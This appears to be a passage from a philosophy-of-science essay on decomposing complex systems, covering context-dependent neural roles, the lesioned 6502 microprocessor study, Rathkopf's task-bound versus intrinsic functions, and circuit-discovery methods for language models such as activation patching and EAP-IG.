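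The relation between two cells can also change while each keeps its own preference. In a 2008 experiment by Marlene Cohen and William Newsome, which Burnston describes in a later paper, monkeys watched moving dots and judged whether they were going up or down in one task, and left or right in another. One cell might prefer motion up and to the left, and another motion up and to the right. Activity in either cell counts towards "up" in the first task, but the two cells count towards opposite answers in the second. The random fluctuations of such cells were more strongly correlated in the up-or-down task, which suggests that the circuit around them had changed.

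Burnston proposes that multiplexing lets the same cells serve different functions without their signals getting mixed up. In multiplexing, the effect of a cell's firing depends on its timing relative to a background rhythm. This rhythm is the combined electrical activity of thousands of neurons, which rises and falls in waves at anywhere from one cycle a second to thirty or more. Suppose a cell fires ten times when an animal sees something light and ten times when it sees something dark. Counting the spikes won't tell the two apart. But if the spikes for light come at the troughs of a wave and those for dark come at the peaks, a receiving cell that responds only at the troughs will respond only to light. Radio works in a similar way, with a receiver picking out one station by its carrier frequency.

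One brain area may be able to influence when cells in another fire. First, the slow waves in the two areas synchronize. Then the slow wave in the second area controls the strength of faster waves there, which closely follow the firing of individual cells.

Burnston uses experiments on this kind of timing to answer the three parts of the holists' second premise. In 2012, Ryan Canolty and colleagues studied cells in a monkey's motor cortex while the monkey either reached for a target or moved a cursor through an electrode placed among the same cells. The firing of individual cells was related to a background wave in a different way during each task. These patterns were repeatable, so the change was more than noise.

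Brain areas may also take on different roles through their interactions with each other. Markus Siegel and colleagues asked people to judge the direction of moving dots and then, after a delay, press a button. During the delay, brain waves in the frontal and parietal areas synchronized. The strength of this synchrony predicted whether the answer would be correct, but not which answer people would give. Siegel and colleagues suggest that these areas keep the evidence available during the delay and link it to the response, which is a different role from detecting the motion or preparing the button press.

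The memory experiments are meant to challenge Rathkopf, because they use the same network measures that are supposed to replace decomposition. People drove a virtual passenger between shops, then answered questions about which shops were close together or which they had visited first. Activity in three brain regions synchronized in both tasks, but at 1 to 4 cycles a second for questions about place and 7 to 10 for questions about order. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, was highly central to the network in both. Prefrontal areas were more central for order, and parietal areas for place. The researchers took these differences as clues to what each region contributes, and proposed that the medial temporal lobe coordinates the slow waves while areas of the cortex reactivate particular memories.

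These studies show that scientists continue to decompose systems that have all three of the properties the holists cite, but not that the decompositions are correct. Most of the evidence is correlational, as Burnston acknowledges, and a change in timing shows that something differs between two tasks without showing what the cells contribute to either. Some researchers have intervened on the waves. Disrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex impaired memory in rodents, and pushing frontal and parietal waves out of step disrupted people's choices. These results make it more likely that the synchrony matters, but the crab experiments come closer to establishing a role, because researchers traced an effect from one identified neuron through another.

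### Does a list for each context generalise?

If every context needs its own list of parts and roles, contextualism might leave only what Burnston calls a "hodgepodge of single cases". A list that is accurate for one occasion would be useless for predicting the next.

Burnston replies that many changes of context make no difference to what a part does, and that finding out which ones do is part of the research. MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so one description covers both cases. In the crab, the link between AB, Int1 and LG keeps the two rhythms coordinated over a range of 14 degrees, so one decomposition covers that range. Feeding makes the peptide's rhythm more frequent but doesn't change which neurons take part, so the same list of participants applies to fed and unfed crabs. Changing the modulator, however, does require a new list. Researchers couldn't have known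 how the effects of temperature, feeding and modulator would differ without testing them.

Such a generalisation can predict something only if we can identify the context without first checking what the part is doing. Otherwise "LPG produces long bursts in contexts where it joins the gastric mill" would be true whatever happened. Naming the peptide is not enough to specify the context. At the low dose in saline, most segments showed no gastric mill rhythm. Fickling and colleagues also found that after one effective application, the next was much less likely to produce the rhythm, and that 2 to 6 hours of washing did not restore the response. The relevant context therefore also includes the dose, the other hormones and the ganglion's recent history.

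If we instead define the context by the rhythm and describe what each neuron does whenever the rhythm occurs, the definition already contains part of the description. Fickling and colleagues identify the rhythm partly by the coordinated bursts of IC, LG, DG and other neurons, so it is not a discovery that these neurons take part. We do learn something from the finding that GM and MG don't take part, because the definition doesn't mention them, and from the finer details of when each participating neuron fires.

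The philosophers Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love raised a related difficulty in 2011. If a mechanism works as it does only because of its context, a full explanation has to include the context. But the context may depend on something earlier, and so on, until the mechanism includes the whole system and its past. Burnston accepts that this could happen in some systems and treats it as an empirical question. In the monkey's motor cortex, for instance, moments when the background wave is weak may clear one pattern of timing and prepare the cells for the next task. If so, one could explain the new task without tracing every earlier one. A single dose can alter the response of the crab's ganglion for hours, so the ganglion evidently doesn't reset as easily.

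### What an account of the switch adds

Silberstein objects that mechanists who accept all this context-dependence are merely describing holism in their own vocabulary. Burnston, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, replies that the two views call for different research, because a mechanist should look for the parts that detect a change of context and reorganise the system in response.

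Burnston uses the example of Plinko, a game in which a ball drops through a board of pegs. Suppose a hidden lever turns some gears and rearranges the pegs into corridors and clearings. The ball now takes different routes, which the overall layout helps explain. But the lever and gears explain why the layout changed, and collisions with individual pegs explain each route. Someone who knew only the two layouts would have two correct descriptions of the board but wouldn't know when each applies.

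Brains may have parts that work like the lever. In a 2020 experiment by Wu and colleagues, mice had to remember a stimulus, compare it with a second one after a delay, and lick left if the two matched or right if they didn't. Disabling the orbitofrontal cortex impaired performance only when it was done while the first stimulus was present, but disabling a motor area called ALM also impaired performance when it was done during the delay. Disabling ALM did not affect simpler tasks in which each stimulus always called for the same response. ALM therefore seems to help combine the first stimulus with the second, rather than just carrying out a decision made elsewhere.

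In the crab, part of how the switch works is already known. The peptide changes LPG's excitability and strengthens a connection from IC to LPG that normally has little effect. These changes explain why LPG can burst slowly and why IC can slow the pyloric rhythm through LPG. Knowing them also lets us predict what would happen under conditions nobody has listed yet, which we couldn't do from a list of which neurons are active under which substance. Another substance with the same effects on excitability and rebound should also enable LPG to burst slowly. But if it left the connection from IC weak, IC should do little to slow the pyloric rhythm.

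Such an account also answers Silberstein better than contextualism does alone. A holist could accept that parts have different roles in different contexts, but explaining that change by the peptide's effects on a particular neuron and a particular connection is ordinary decomposition, applied to the change.

But the experimenters added the peptide themselves, so the cause of the reorganisation was outside the system. In a living crab, a neuron called MCN5 releases the peptide, and neurons in the ganglion send signals back to MCN5. The circuits may therefore help to control their own reorganisation, and this kind of mutual dependence leads holists to give up on decomposition.

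Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard argue in *Not Every Thing Must Go*, a reply to the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, that loops are not enough to justify this. When the body cools, signals from temperature sensors reach the hypothalamus, which sets off shivering. The muscles generate heat, the sensors detect it, and the shivering stops. Each stage in the loop affects the next, yet physiologists worked out the loop by finding what its parts contribute. The comparison gives the mechanist only limited support, because muscles in this loop do the same thing each time round, whereas feedback to MCN5 could change what LPG does. Bathing the ganglion in peptide removes that feedback from the experiment. To find out whether the switch can be studied separately in the animal, researchers would have to leave the loop intact and measure how much the ganglion's own activity changes the release of the peptide.

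## Being needed for a task and having it as a function

Physiologists could say what the crab's LPG neuron does because they followed its effects through the neurons around it. If they had only killed it, they would have learned just that the pyloric rhythm varies less without it. Many brain experiments go little further. The experimenter damages an area, finds a task the animal can no longer do, and names the area after the task. An experiment on a computer chip shows how wrong such a name can be.

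### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

The MOS 6502 microprocessor powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 active transistors (electrical switches) connect, and wrote a simulator that tracks every one of them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the simulator to try the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely.

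In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn and tried to start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A game passed if the system drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any of another 200 stopped two games, and any of another 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to one more than the 3,510 transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.) On average, a game depended on about 1,755 transistors, and only about 62 of those mattered to that game alone.

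The counts are an imperfect measure of which transistors a game needs. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it stuck on, and a transistor stuck on can do harm that a missing one would not. Some of the chip's transistors connect a register, a small store for one number, to wires that other parts share. If such a transistor is stuck on, the register may interfere with everything else on those wires. The 1,565 transistors that could be disabled without harm aren't necessarily idle either, because the test covered only the start of each game. A transistor that first matters when the player jumps would have seemed unnecessary.

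The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game do well on two measures that researchers also apply to circuits in language models. Necessity is how far a behaviour fails when a part is removed, and specificity is how much more the removal damages that behaviour than others. Lesions can hardly give stronger evidence than this, yet Jonas and Kording raise the possibility of "a Donkey Kong transistor" only to reject it. They call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as those in an adder, that any program can use.

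It is easy to slip from saying that a part is needed for a task to saying that the task is its function. In the 2016 preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude the transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. They changed this to "uniquely necessary" in the published version.

### How an adder can look like part of a game

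The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, executes it, and starts again. Many instructions use the arithmetic logic unit, which contains an adder. The adder adds column by column, as people do on paper, but in binary, so its columns are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on. In each column, a small circuit adds one digit from each number and any carry from the previous column, then produces one digit of the answer and a carry for the next column.

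Suppose damage to one transistor leaves the carry out of the ones column stuck at 0, and damage to another does the same to the carry out of the twos column. The table shows what the adder would then produce.

| Sum | Intact | No carry from the ones column | No carry from the twos column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If a game adds 1 and 1 while it starts up, but never 2 and 2 or 3 and 1, the first fault might crash it, while the second would not affect it. The opposite would hold for a game that adds only 2 and 2. Each transistor would be needed for just one of the two games, but only because of the numbers the games happen to add.

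The name "Donkey Kong transistor" puts the capacity to be explained (ψ) where the part's role (φ) should be in Cummins's formula. Here ψ is running Donkey Kong, and φ is helping to pass on a carry. The transistor is a component when running Donkey Kong is the function to be explained, but it would play the same role in a payroll program.

Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor perform the same mathematical operation at every step. This would help reveal the adder but would not be enough, because a program that only adds still has to fetch and decode its instructions, and damage to the parts that do this would stop it too. One would need several short programs that differ only in the operation they repeat, such as adding, copying a number, or comparing two numbers digit by digit. Damage to the fetching machinery would stop all of them, while damage to the adder would spoil addition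 but not copying. It would probably spoil subtraction as well, since processors usually subtract by adding a negative number, so it would be a mistake to tie the adder even to the "add" instruction.

The experimenter would also have to vary the numbers and check the answers, not just record whether the program ran. With the first fault, the answer is too small by 2 whenever both numbers are odd, and is otherwise correct. One would expect this if the damaged part carried from the ones column, and it is hard to think of another explanation.

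In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes the more direct approach of setting the state of a small circuit and reading its output. Repeating this for every module would show what each one does. But this requires knowing where the modules are, and Benster points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. Jonas and Kording had a milder form of the same difficulty, and remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

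### What a double dissociation can show

Neuropsychologists put particular weight on double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs one task but not another, and a different lesion does the reverse. In the textbook case, a patient with damage towards the front of the brain's left hemisphere struggles to speak but understands most of what other people say, while a patient with damage further back speaks fluently but understands little.

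Two lesions are better evidence than one because a single lesion may just affect the harder task. Suppose that two tasks draw on the same resource, and that the first needs 8 units of it and the second needs 5. A lesion that leaves 6 units will impair the first task and spare the second, even though both use the same resource. But no loss of that resource can impair the second task and spare the first, since anything that leaves fewer than 5 units also leaves fewer than 8. A double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs only the first task and another impairs only the second, therefore rules out this explanation and is good evidence that the two tasks don't depend on all the same things in the same way.

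A double dissociation is much weaker evidence that each task has its own mechanism. The two faults in the table form a double dissociation between computing 1 + 1 and computing 2 + 2, but both are in the same adder, and the damaged parts do the same job in neighbouring columns.

A double dissociation doesn't even require two parts. If the carry from the ones column were stuck at 1 instead of 0, the adder would still get 1 + 1 right, but it would give 5 for 2 + 1. Damaging a single wire in two different ways can therefore produce a double dissociation between adding two odd numbers and adding any other pair. That doesn't mean the chip has one mechanism for pairs of odd numbers and another for the rest.

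Inferring that the spared task makes no use of the damaged part is also risky. A game might compute a wrong number and still draw its first frame. Jonas and Kording note that other brain regions can take over from a damaged one. Lesions don't always impair behavior, either. Benster describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. When they targeted an area that researchers thought was important for swimming and posture, the fish swam more often.

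Double dissociations become more useful as researchers add tasks. Researchers can infer little from the results for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 alone, except that the two sums differ somehow. Results for a hundred sums would show which pairs of digits cause the errors, and so what the damaged part normally does.

### Whether the chip is a fair comparison

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Many programs can run on the same chip, but in a brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections. Brains also have more backups than chips do, and evolution has specialised them for tasks such as quickly spotting an angry face.

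The 6502 came out in 1975 and Donkey Kong in 1981, so nobody can have designed a transistor for the game, and on a selected-effect theory running the game can't be any transistor's function. But evolution or practice may have shaped a brain area for the very task that fails without it. The chip experiment therefore leaves open whether some parts of a brain have tasks as their functions. It does show that necessity and specificity aren't enough to establish this, since some transistors are needed for only one of the three games. Showing that an area is for recognising faces takes further evidence, perhaps about how the area developed or how it responds to other things people see.

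### Functions bound to a task

Some philosophers think that a task is a poor description of even a specialised brain area. In 1993 the neuroscientists Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez wrote that "there is no tennis forehand area in the brain". Hardly anyone disagrees, but it is less clear why the idea of such an area is so implausible. A forehand may be too specific, or too remote from anything that evolution could have selected for. In *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, Rathkopf (2013) argues that the reason is more general, since no brain area has a behavioural task, such as hitting a forehand, as its principal function.

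The target of the argument is what Rathkopf calls a task-bound function. A function is task-bound if it meets two conditions:

- Its description refers essentially to a behavioural task from an experimental paradigm (a standard procedure for producing some effect) in which researchers manipulate features of the environment.
- Researchers ascribe it to a brain area that they identify by its anatomy.

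The second condition excludes claims that are true by definition. If "the forehand area" just meant whichever tissue produces forehands, finding that this area produces forehands would not be a discovery.

Rathkopf's main example is the hippocampus. By 1984 Nestor Schmajuk could list 20 theories of what it does, and others have followed. One is that it records a map of space, which explains why rats without a working hippocampus can't remember where a platform is hidden under cloudy water. Another is that it makes indirect inferences from one learned association to another, based on tasks in which animals link smells with food. A third is that it inhibits behaviour, based on the finding that rats with damage to one part of it don't freeze when they sense danger.

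These theories of the hippocampus have surprisingly little in common, given how little its structure varies. It has an intricate layering found nowhere else in the mammalian brain, and some researchers have speculated that a person could manage with a macaque's hippocampus. This suggests that it does something in particular. Rathkopf thinks there are so many theories because each one fits the results of a single family of experiments.

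### Explaining a structure by its function

Task-bound functions are not useless on this view. Their limitations depend on which way the explanation runs.

Sometimes researchers already know a function and look for the structure that carries it out. They knew that the retina detects light long before they found out how the molecule retinal changes shape and separates from the proteins around it. Rathkopf calls such explanations functionally oriented, and grants that task-bound functions are crucial to finding them.

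At other times researchers know a structure and want to know why it is there. Anatomists had long seen that a fatty sheath, myelin, covers some nerve fibres and has gaps at intervals. In 1949 Andrew Huxley and Robert Stämpfli gathered evidence that the sheath stops current from leaking, so that signals travel faster from gap to gap. That explained both the gaps and the fatty material. Rathkopf compares this to finding an odd device in an antique shop, with a ring, a lever and an x-shaped blade, and learning that it removes the stones from olives. These explanations are structurally oriented, and Rathkopf argues that task-bound functions can't provide them.

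The argument starts from the assumption that each brain area has only one function. If so, the theories of the hippocampus contradict one another, and at most one can be true. But each theory covers only the narrow range of the area's activity that one sort of experiment brings out, so there is no good reason to pick any of them as the true one. This argument works only against theories that claim to give *the* function of the hippocampus. The hippocampus can be necessary both for finding platforms and for linking smells with food, just as the adder can be necessary for two games.

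If an area has several functions and performs different ones in different situations, the contradictions disappear, but the list of functions has no end. A task-bound function is defined by its task, so changing the task in a relevant way produces a new function, and one more experiment could refute any claim to have the complete list. Even a very long list would not make sense of two puzzling features at once, as the discovery about myelin did.

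Saying that the hippocampus predicts sequences would shorten the list, since many of the memory tasks involve that, but Rathkopf argues that this description is too general to explain the area's structure. Some neuroscientists say much the same of the whole brain, and a function that every area shares can't explain why one of them has its own peculiar structure. Similarly, saying that an antibody supports the immune system doesn't explain its shape, because all antibodies do that. The explanation has to mention the particular molecule that the antibody fits.

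A critic could also object that the argument implies that genes have endless functions too, if one can always choose another containing system. Relative to the cell nucleus, a gene functions to help start the production of RNA, but relative to the nervous system, it may function to regulate the growth of new neurons. Rathkopf answers that only finitely many biological pathways connect a gene to the systems around it, whereas the number of possible tasks is limited only by experimenters' ingenuity.

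The theories of the hippocampus lack a rule that is general enough to cover the listed tasks and specific enough to apply to the hippocampus but not to its neighbours. The real problem is probably this missing rule rather than the length of the list, since a short rule can generate even an endless list, such as all the sums that an ideal adder could do.

### Intrinsic function

Rathkopf's alternative is meant to supply one. It describes a brain area by what it does to the signals that pass through it, using this schema:

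The function of brain area A is to transform signal S in manner Φ.

Here Φ is a mathematical operation, which depends on the area's fine anatomy, and S can include where the signal comes from and where it is going. Two areas with the same anatomy can therefore have different functions. For example, William Levy and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the hippocampus is an "associator of last resort", which links patterns too different for any other area to connect. This function is defined without reference to mazes or smells. It also helps to explain the structure of the hippocampus, because linking such patterns depends on features such as how densely its cells connect and how strongly they inhibit one another.

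Rathkopf places three demands on such a function. It should apply across tasks and across the broader domains into which psychologists divide the mind, such as attention and language. In 2000, Roberto Cabeza and Lars Nyberg reviewed 275 brain-imaging studies and found that one parietal area was consistently active in studies of attention, imagery and several sorts of memory. Researchers in each field had usually explained the activity in their own field's terms.

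The last demand is that one should be able to state the function without mentioning behaviour. It rests on the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle's work on the resting brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A task raises the brain's consumption by only about 5%, and Raichle concludes that internal needs drive much of what the brain does. This demand has weaker support than the other two, because an idling engine also burns fuel, and its function still has to do with driving.

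"Intrinsic" here means internal to the nervous system, not to the part. For example, suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND, but if a low voltage stands for 1, the same gate computes OR. One can tell which it computes only by looking at the rest of the circuit, and Rathkopf's schema allows for this by including the signal's origin and destination. So an intrinsic function is still relative to a system that contains the part, but that system is now a circuit in the brain rather than an animal doing a task.

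A brain area may also perform more than one transformation. The peptide changes how LPG responds to its inputs, and if brain areas are like LPG, Φ will need a different value for each context, as Burnston's contextualism predicts.

### The case for task-bound functions

Rathkopf's standard is demanding, and researchers often have good reasons to use a weaker one. Fixing the task limits how many other processes could interfere, which makes a hypothesis about a mechanism much easier to test. The philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan has argued that different experimental protocols may well reveal different mechanisms for different phenomena. If so, a researcher who leaves out the task may be treating several mechanisms as one.

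For some purposes, it is enough to know that a part is needed for a task. A surgeon who wants to spare a patient's speech has to know which tissue speech depends on, but doesn't need to know what that tissue computes. Neuroscientists have proposed at least four classes of function for Broca's area, the textbook site of speech production, and still disagree about whether any of them is right.

Results tied to particular tasks are also among the best evidence for more general functions. Rathkopf recommends collecting all the tasks that activate an area and asking what they have in common, which is roughly how one would infer a missing carry from a list of failed sums. In 2008 Marcie Penner-Wilger and Michael Anderson used this method on an area that is active both when people keep track of their fingers and when they represent numbers. They proposed that in both cases the area acts as an array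 of pointers, or slots that can each refer to something stored elsewhere.

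## Circuits for different tasks in language models

Researchers look for circuits in a language model by disturbing one part after another to see which disturbances impair performance on a task, much as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. Engineers did not design the model's heads and blocks for particular jobs, so researchers have no blueprint to check their results against. They have to rely on the task, and small choices in how they specify it can change which parts they find.

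### From a task to a circuit

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a task as a set of paired prompts and a score. In one task, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which a good model continues with "are". The corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The score is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. The researcher must also choose the units, such as whole heads and MLP blocks, and a cut-off for how much a unit must matter to be included in the circuit.

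Activation patching then tests each unit. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and stores its internal values, then runs it on the clean prompt again with one unit's output replaced by its stored value from the corrupted prompt. If the score drops sharply, that unit carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Zeroing h2 in the two-unit network happened to produce the state for a different pair of numbers, whereas patching deliberately substitutes a value from an input the experimenter picks.

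The choice of corrupted prompt is therefore very important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several prompt pairs for a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

| Pair of prompts | What patching locates |
|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | Parts that deal with the landmark and recall its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Parts that store the language of the prompt |
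| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the same words with "country" in place of "city" | Parts that determine which fact about the landmark to recall |

Comparing two prompts does not reveal the parts of a language model that respond the same way to both. For example, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a question about which country each leads can locate the parts that distinguish the two people, but not any part that makes the answer a country.

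Even a minor change to the corrupted prompt can change the circuit. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt replaces the starting year with one that rules out almost no endings. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the circuit can differ substantially depending on whether that year ends in "01" or "00", although most people would describe the task the same way in both cases.

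The direction of patching also affects which heads count as components, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose two heads feed a third part that responds only when both are active. Patching a corrupted value into either head during a clean run breaks the behaviour, so both heads count. Patching a clean value into one head during a corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other head is still corrupted, so neither counts. If either head is enough by itself, the results are reversed.

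GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its heads and blocks, and patching them one at a time is slow. Researchers often estimate the effects instead, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when a value changes slightly. If a unit's value is z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of patching it is

(z′ − z) × (gradient of the score at z).

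Estimating the effect of patching from the gradient can fail badly when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score equals the unit's value up to 3 and stays at 3 above that. If the unit's value is 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the score from 3 to 1. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, instead averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. Between 1 and 5, the gradient is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the change in the unit's value, −4, gives the correct change in the score, −2.

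Once every unit or connection has a score, the researcher applies the cut-off. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the connections and retain at least 85% of the model's performance when all the other connections carry corrupted values. The circuit's size is sensitive to the cut-off. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried eleven cut-offs on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Moving one step away from their chosen value made the circuit two to three times larger or smaller.

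The usual procedure also averages the scores over all prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model handles every prompt the same way, and that no step checks this assumption.

### Reuse across two tasks

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit for a specific task in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit lets GPT-2 small complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They grouped its 26 attention heads into seven classes, including heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy a name into the answer.

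Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for naming the colour of an object described in the prompt. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer, but the repetition indicates which name to avoid in one task and where to find the colour in the other. Adjusting four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit raised accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 93.7%. The researchers took the overlap as evidence that the model reuses general-purpose parts for different tasks.

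The repair supports their account of these two tasks, both of which involve choosing from a list and copying. It does not show how much overlap to expect between tasks with less in common.

### Six tasks, five models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared more varied tasks. The models they studied could add two-digit numbers, evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)", complete the sentence about Mary and John, answer a multiple-choice question about colours in a passage, and answer easy and hard science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had at most four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

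For each task, the researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by taking the highest-scoring tenth of the units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these 1,000 circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with the single neurons inside MLP blocks. One model might have a few hundred heads and blocks but well over 200,000 of these neurons.

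They also scored the units in two ways, with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a difference in values by a gradient, but it calculates the gradient as if some of the model's nonlinear steps were fixed multipliers.

Reuse measures how much of an example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the units, hardly any unit would appear in half the examples' circuits, and reuse would be close to zero. To measure necessity, Li and Subramani take the difference in accuracy between zeroing the circuit and zeroing a random set of units of the same size, and divide it by the model's original accuracy. To measure specificity, they compare the damage from zeroing a task's own circuit with the average damage from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits.

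| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

When the units are heads and blocks, the same ones recur across different examples of a task. But removing the circuit for addition, for example, hurts addition only slightly more than removing the circuit for science questions does. When the units are neurons, removing a task's own circuit hurts that task far more than removing another task's circuit, but the task's circuit covers only about 4% of what the model uses on a typical example. Replacing the units' values with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

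Much of the poor specificity under EAP-IG probably comes from the MLP blocks. For every task, the typical example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B included between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 blocks. Removing any task's circuit therefore disables most of the blocks, which would probably impair performance on the other tasks too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition included every block. That also weakens the necessity test, because the random set is supposed to contain the same mixture of heads and blocks as the circuit, and no blocks were left for it.

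Under RelP, the heads and blocks did little more damage than a random set of the same make-up. They may therefore not be especially important for any of the tasks, so their low specificity doesn't show that they are important for all of them.

Li and Subramani also removed the parts that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the parts. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its parts were removed, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. So some heads and blocks seem to matter much more to one task than to others.

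The circuit of neurons for the Mary and John task failed in another way, because removing it did not lower accuracy. A follow-up on one model, with learned features as units, suggests that the parts shared across examples encode the sentence template, while the parts that pick out the right name vary from example to example. If so, a circuit that keeps only the shared parts would leave out the ones that pick out the name.

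The corrupted prompts also limit what some of these circuits can explain. For the science questions, these prompts only reorder the answers, so a part that tracks the letter of the right answer will score highly, while a part that carries a relevant fact equally well in both prompts will score close to zero. These are therefore circuits for picking the right letter, and most of the knowledge behind that choice may lie outside them.

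### How much the method selects

With heads and blocks as units, Li and Subramani found that one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more than two methods' circuits for the same task. They measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.56 for two different tasks under EAP-IG, but only 0.23 for the same task under the two methods. If each circuit had 100 parts, the circuits for different tasks would share about 72, and the two methods' circuits for one task would share about 37.

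The figure of 0.56 largely reflects EAP-IG's preference for MLP blocks, so it is not enough to show that the method affects the selection of parts more than the task does. Under RelP, different tasks shared only 11% to 31% of the parts in their combined circuits, which is about as much as the two methods' circuits shared for one task. When the units were neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16, more than the circuits for different tasks, which hardly overlapped except for the easy and hard science questions. The task therefore clearly affects which neurons a method selects, but an overlap of 0.16 is too low to predict most of the circuit from the task alone.

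The same method can find very different circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes the Mary and John sentences, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each produced the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections that appeared in at least one of them.

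The researchers deliberately looked for different circuits, so their result does not show how much circuits vary in ordinary use. The search might also have produced a circuit that does the task in a way the intact model does not. Still, removing either set of connections reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Low overlap between the circuits for two tasks is weak evidence that the model handles them by different mechanisms, since two circuits for one task can overlap just as little.

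The way researchers test a circuit can also hide how much they have left out of it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections their method had selected, some circuits performed much worse, by up to 85 percentage points, than when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected parts. Researchers who used only the second test might attribute a circuit's performance to the selected connections when it also depended on others.

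Different methods sometimes pick out different parts because they test different things. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one part from the trained model into the base model to test whether the change to that part's own weights helps to restore the ability. Activation patching, which copies activations instead, can also pick out a part that merely collects or amplifies a signal from earlier parts. By combining the two methods, they traced instruction-following from early parts that seem to carry the change, through middle-layer heads that gather and route it, to later parts that turn it into a response.

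A researcher who wants to know where training stored an ability should expect a different list of parts from one who wants to know which parts the signal passes through. Choosing a method therefore partly means specifying the function to be explained more precisely. But EAP-IG and RelP are both meant to estimate the effects of patching activations, and their scores for the same example were still only weakly correlated (0.36), so differences in the function being explained don't account for all of their disagreement.

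### The same facts with a different question

Overlap between circuits also does not show whether a shared part does the same thing in each task. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) by keeping the facts in a prompt fixed and changing only the question.

Each prompt described three places with made-up names, here called A, B and C, and stated whether A was linked to B, B to C, and A directly to C. One task asked whether both links on the route through B were present, and the other asked whether the direct link was. The researchers focused on cases where the two questions had opposite answers, such as when the route through B existed but the direct link did not.

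Researchers chose three attention heads at increasing depths in each of five models, and a later point in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which all parts of a model add their results. They shifted a head's output slightly and measured the effect on the later heads and on the residual stream. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, but reduced its influence on the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346. The pattern of influence also changed in the other four models.

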